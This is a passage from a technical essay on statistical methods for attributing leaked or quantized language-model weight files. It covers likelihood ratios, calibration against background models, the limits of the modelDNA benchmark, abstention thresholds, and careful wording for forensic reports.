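The scores of independent models form the background distribution. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016), a simulation study, found that similarity alone does not give a meaningful likelihood ratio, because it leaves out how common that degree of similarity is. Zhang and colleagues measured AttnDiff scores of 0.945 to 1.000 for GPTQ copies of four base models. A score of 0.945 is strong evidence of a connection if unrelated models typically score as low as Zhang and colleagues report, but much weaker evidence if they typically score as high as Tang and colleagues report.

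The analyst also has to convert the background models in the same way as the suspect file. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on how a model responds to repeated tokens. On its measure of agreement, an 8-bit copy scored 0.90 against its original, and a model trained on a deduplicated version of the data scored 0.64. A 4-bit copy scored 0.01 with one scale per output channel and 0.18 with a scale for every 128 weights, which is closer to common formats. Both 4-bit scores are lower than that of the model trained on different data, so an analyst who set the threshold using 16-bit models would reject the true parent.

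Heavy rounding could also raise the scores of unrelated models, for example if it made them all repeat the same common words. The analyst therefore needs converted examples of both related and unrelated pairs.

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) likewise says that the texts used to calibrate a writing-style comparison must reflect the conditions of the case, although nobody has clearly defined how similar they need to be. For a leaked Q4_K_M file, a sensible minimum would be to calibrate on models of similar size and design that were also quantized to Q4_K_M, with an importance matrix if the suspect file was made with one. If the suspect file is a merge, the calibration set should include merges of unrelated models.

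Confidence in an attribution depends more on the number of independently trained models in the comparison than on the number of files. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with seven independent models of the same shape. None scored above 0.0004, while CodeLlama, a heavily trained descendant, scored 0.336. Even with this gap, ranking a suspect against seven models cannot give a p-value below 1/8. Quantizing each of the seven in ten formats would produce 70 files but would not lower that limit, because only seven of the models would be independent.

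### What a tiny p-value leaves open

The row-order test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this shortage by using shuffled versions of the reference model as its background. But even a p-value as small as Miqu's is not the probability that the two models are independent, let alone the probability that a named developer did not make the suspect model.

Suppose 500 organizations have fine-tuned Llama 2 70B. All their models would probably get similarly tiny p-values against Llama 2. A match would rule out independently trained models but leave all 500 organizations as possible developers, and the likelihood ratio between any two of them would be about 1.

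Some methods have trouble even identifying descent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that two earlier lineage tests, which it compared with its own method, sometimes misclassified other members of the same family, or unrelated models, as direct descendants.

A developer's private records can narrow the possible origins of a leaked model. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can connect a model to one training run, but it also detects fine-tunes, so someone else could have trained the model after that run. Planted marks that survive further training have the same limitation. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark that the developer reads from the meaning of a model's answers, and reports that it remained highly robust under 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Finding this mark in a leaked file would be strong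 evidence that the file descends from a marked model, but someone else could still have trained it last.

The Forensic Science Regulator separates questions about the source of material from questions about what somebody did and whether it was an offence. Comparing weights helps answer questions about source. Who copied a file from a company's server is a question about what somebody did, and a court decides whether the copying was theft.

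### What modelDNA's benchmark supports

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on models whose developers had documented the parents. The tool compared each of 13 derived models with eight candidates and ranked the true parent first every time. It also made no false matches in 107 "hard negatives" (pairs of models from different families). The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave a wrong one was 0.66.

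Detection and false-positive rates of 100% and 0% would again give an infinite ratio, so the calculation needs 95% limits. These are the rates at which a perfect result would still occur 5% of the time:

Detection rate: 0.05^(1/13) = 0.79

False-positive rate: 1 − 0.05^(1/107) = 0.028

Likelihood ratio: 0.79 / 0.028 ≈ 30

The benchmark alone therefore supports a likelihood ratio of about 30 for a positive verdict. On the Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 means the result is "more probable" under one explanation than the other, and "much more probable" starts at 100.

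Even a ratio of 30 may be too high, because the 107 pairs reuse the same models. Thakur and Khoury point out that the number of independent starting points limits how much such comparisons can show. The benchmark's models come from six families, which form only 15 pairs. Counting each family and each pair of families once would change the limits to 61% and 18% and reduce the ratio to about 3. This calculation is pessimistic, since several fine-tunes of one base provide some extra information.

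The benchmark also provides little evidence about compressed files. Its only quantized copy was the GPTQ file. Bin Adil and Aamir scored that file and the expanded model SOLAR-10.7B separately from the other models because they expected the tool to abstain on both. Counting these two as missed matches would lower the detection limit to 64% and the ratio to about 23. The Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B gave a very clear result, but it was a single file.

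Searching a large collection increases the risk of a false match. If the false-positive rate were 2.8%, comparing an independent model with all 37 models in modelDNA's database would produce at least one false match about 65% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. PCAST advises experts to correct for the number of candidates they searched.

These counts understate the value of a very close match, because they treat a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Two unrelated lists of half a million weights have practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.998. With a match that close, the main risk is a mistake by the analyst or the software. If one analysis in 1,000 produced a false match because somebody mixed up two files or mislabelled a reference model, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1,000, however small the p-value. A second analyst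 who downloads the files again and uses different software can reduce this risk.

### Evidence with a common cause

Suppose cosine similarity, singular values and activations each give a likelihood ratio of 30. Multiplying them would give 27,000, but this is valid only if the three results are independent under each explanation, and all three depend on the same weights. If each test has a 3% false-positive rate and the false positives occur on the same models, all three will be wrong together 3% of the time and the combined ratio will stay close to 30. The Regulator warns that such double-counting overstates the evidence.

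Header fields such as the model name and organization can also share a cause, and an analyst should then count them as one piece of evidence. If somebody mislabelled the reference model, every comparison with it will be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues proved that p-values from different layers are independent when the models are independent, which let them combine the p-values. Reordering the hidden units in one layer does not affect the other layers. Their proof does not cover combining the weight-based and activation-based versions of the test on the same layer.

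It is safer to combine related scores by calibrating them together on pairs with known histories. modelDNA does this with logistic regression, which turns its four similarity scores into one probability. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the regression to artificial pairs, so an output of 0.94 is not a measured 94% chance, and they trust the rankings more than the exact probabilities.

Multiplying is easier to justify when the evidence comes from separate sources. A server log of an unusual download and a close match between weights are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The analyst still has to check that both bear on the same question, because the log may be evidence about who leaked the model, while the weights are evidence only about which model it is.

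### When to abstain

modelDNA reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports a possible family connection that the evidence does not settle. If two candidates from one family both pass 0.90 and are within 0.03 of each other, it declares a tie. This can happen when a fine-tune matches two closely related versions of Mistral 7B.

Bin Adil and Aamir describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty in their benchmark, but the wrong parent scored 0.66. A threshold of 0.50 would have produced a false match, which shows why the range is useful.

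A false accusation is arguably the worst error an attribution tool can make. After a missed match, an investigator can often try another test, but a false accusation can damage a company's reputation or get an employee fired. A later correction may not repair the harm.

The threshold for making an accusation can reflect how much more harm a false accusation does than a missed match. If it does nine times as much harm, an accusation is justified only when the probability of a match exceeds 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1). If it does 99 times as much, the probability must exceed 0.99. Whoever acts on the report should set this threshold, and the analyst should keep it separate from the likelihood ratio.

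A poor method can also look accurate if many of its results are inconclusive. PCAST gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its false-positive rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of the conclusive results. Developers of attribution tools should therefore publish the number of inconclusive results and calculate the false-positive rate from conclusive results only.

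### Confidence for each kind of copy

The next table assumes that nobody has disguised the file and that the analyst has suitable reference models, including every close candidate for the version. The last two columns also assume that the developer planted a different mark in each customer's copy and will help read them. Without that help, the weights usually provide little evidence about the developer and none about the leaker.

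"Measured" means that a published experiment tested this kind of copy, often on only a few models. "Inferred" means that the rating follows from arithmetic or related experiments. The ratings are judgments, not calculated probabilities.

| Copy | Ancestry | Version | Developer | Leaker (whose copy leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Very high (measured) | High (measured for exact matches, inferred for close versions) | High (measured) | High (measured) |
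| 4-bit | Very high (measured) | High (inferred) | High (measured) | High (measured for GPTQ, inferred for GGUF) |
| 2-bit | High (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Uncertain (inferred) | High to very low, depending on the quantization method (measured) |
| Dequantized file | Same as the quantized file (inferred) | Same as the quantized file (inferred) | Same as the quantized file (inferred) | Same as the quantized file (inferred) |
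| Averaged merge | High for parents among the candidates (measured at 16 bits) | Moderate, lower if the parents are very similar (inferred) | High to none, depending on the mark and the model's share (measured) | Low to moderate (inferred) |
| Stacked merge | High after matching the layers (measured at 16 bits) | High for each copied layer (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) |

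For merges, the ratings apply to each parent's contribution, and quantizing the merge afterwards lowers them further.

### Wording for a report

Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, argue that readers should assign their own likelihood ratio instead of adopting the expert's. To do so, readers need to know how many tests the expert ran, under what conditions and with what results. A statement that the method "has been validated" doesn't give them this information.

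The Regulator advises experts who have only one side's explanation not to call their findings "consistent with" it, because the findings may also be consistent with another. Naming both explanations is clearer. modelDNA's standard wording uses "consistent with", although the tool prints the background scores next to it. When the calibration data are limited, the Regulator recommends giving an order of magnitude instead of an exact ratio.

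If the Northmoor file scored 0.93 in the earlier example, the report could read:

> The file scored 0.93 in the analyst's comparison with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In tests on models converted to the same format, 80 of 100 plain copies, 70 of 100 pairs from the same family and none of 100 independent pairs scored 0.90 or more. In the analyst's opinion, the result is 10 to 100 times more probable if the file belongs to the same family as Meta's model than if somebody trained it independently. The result is about equally probable for a plain copy and a fine-tune. The test does not identify who developed, converted or leaked the file.

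If Northmoor then supplied its original and the analyst reproduced the file's quantized tensors from it, the report could add:

> The file's quantized tensors are identical to those the analyst produced from the model Northmoor supplied. This match is very strong evidence that the file is a conversion of that model or of one almost identical to it. The match does not show how the file left the company or who took it.

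Negative results also need careful wording. "The analyst did not detect Northmoor's mark" describes the test result. The analyst can defend the stronger claim that "the file does not contain Northmoor's mark" only if the same test reliably finds the mark in copies converted in the same way.
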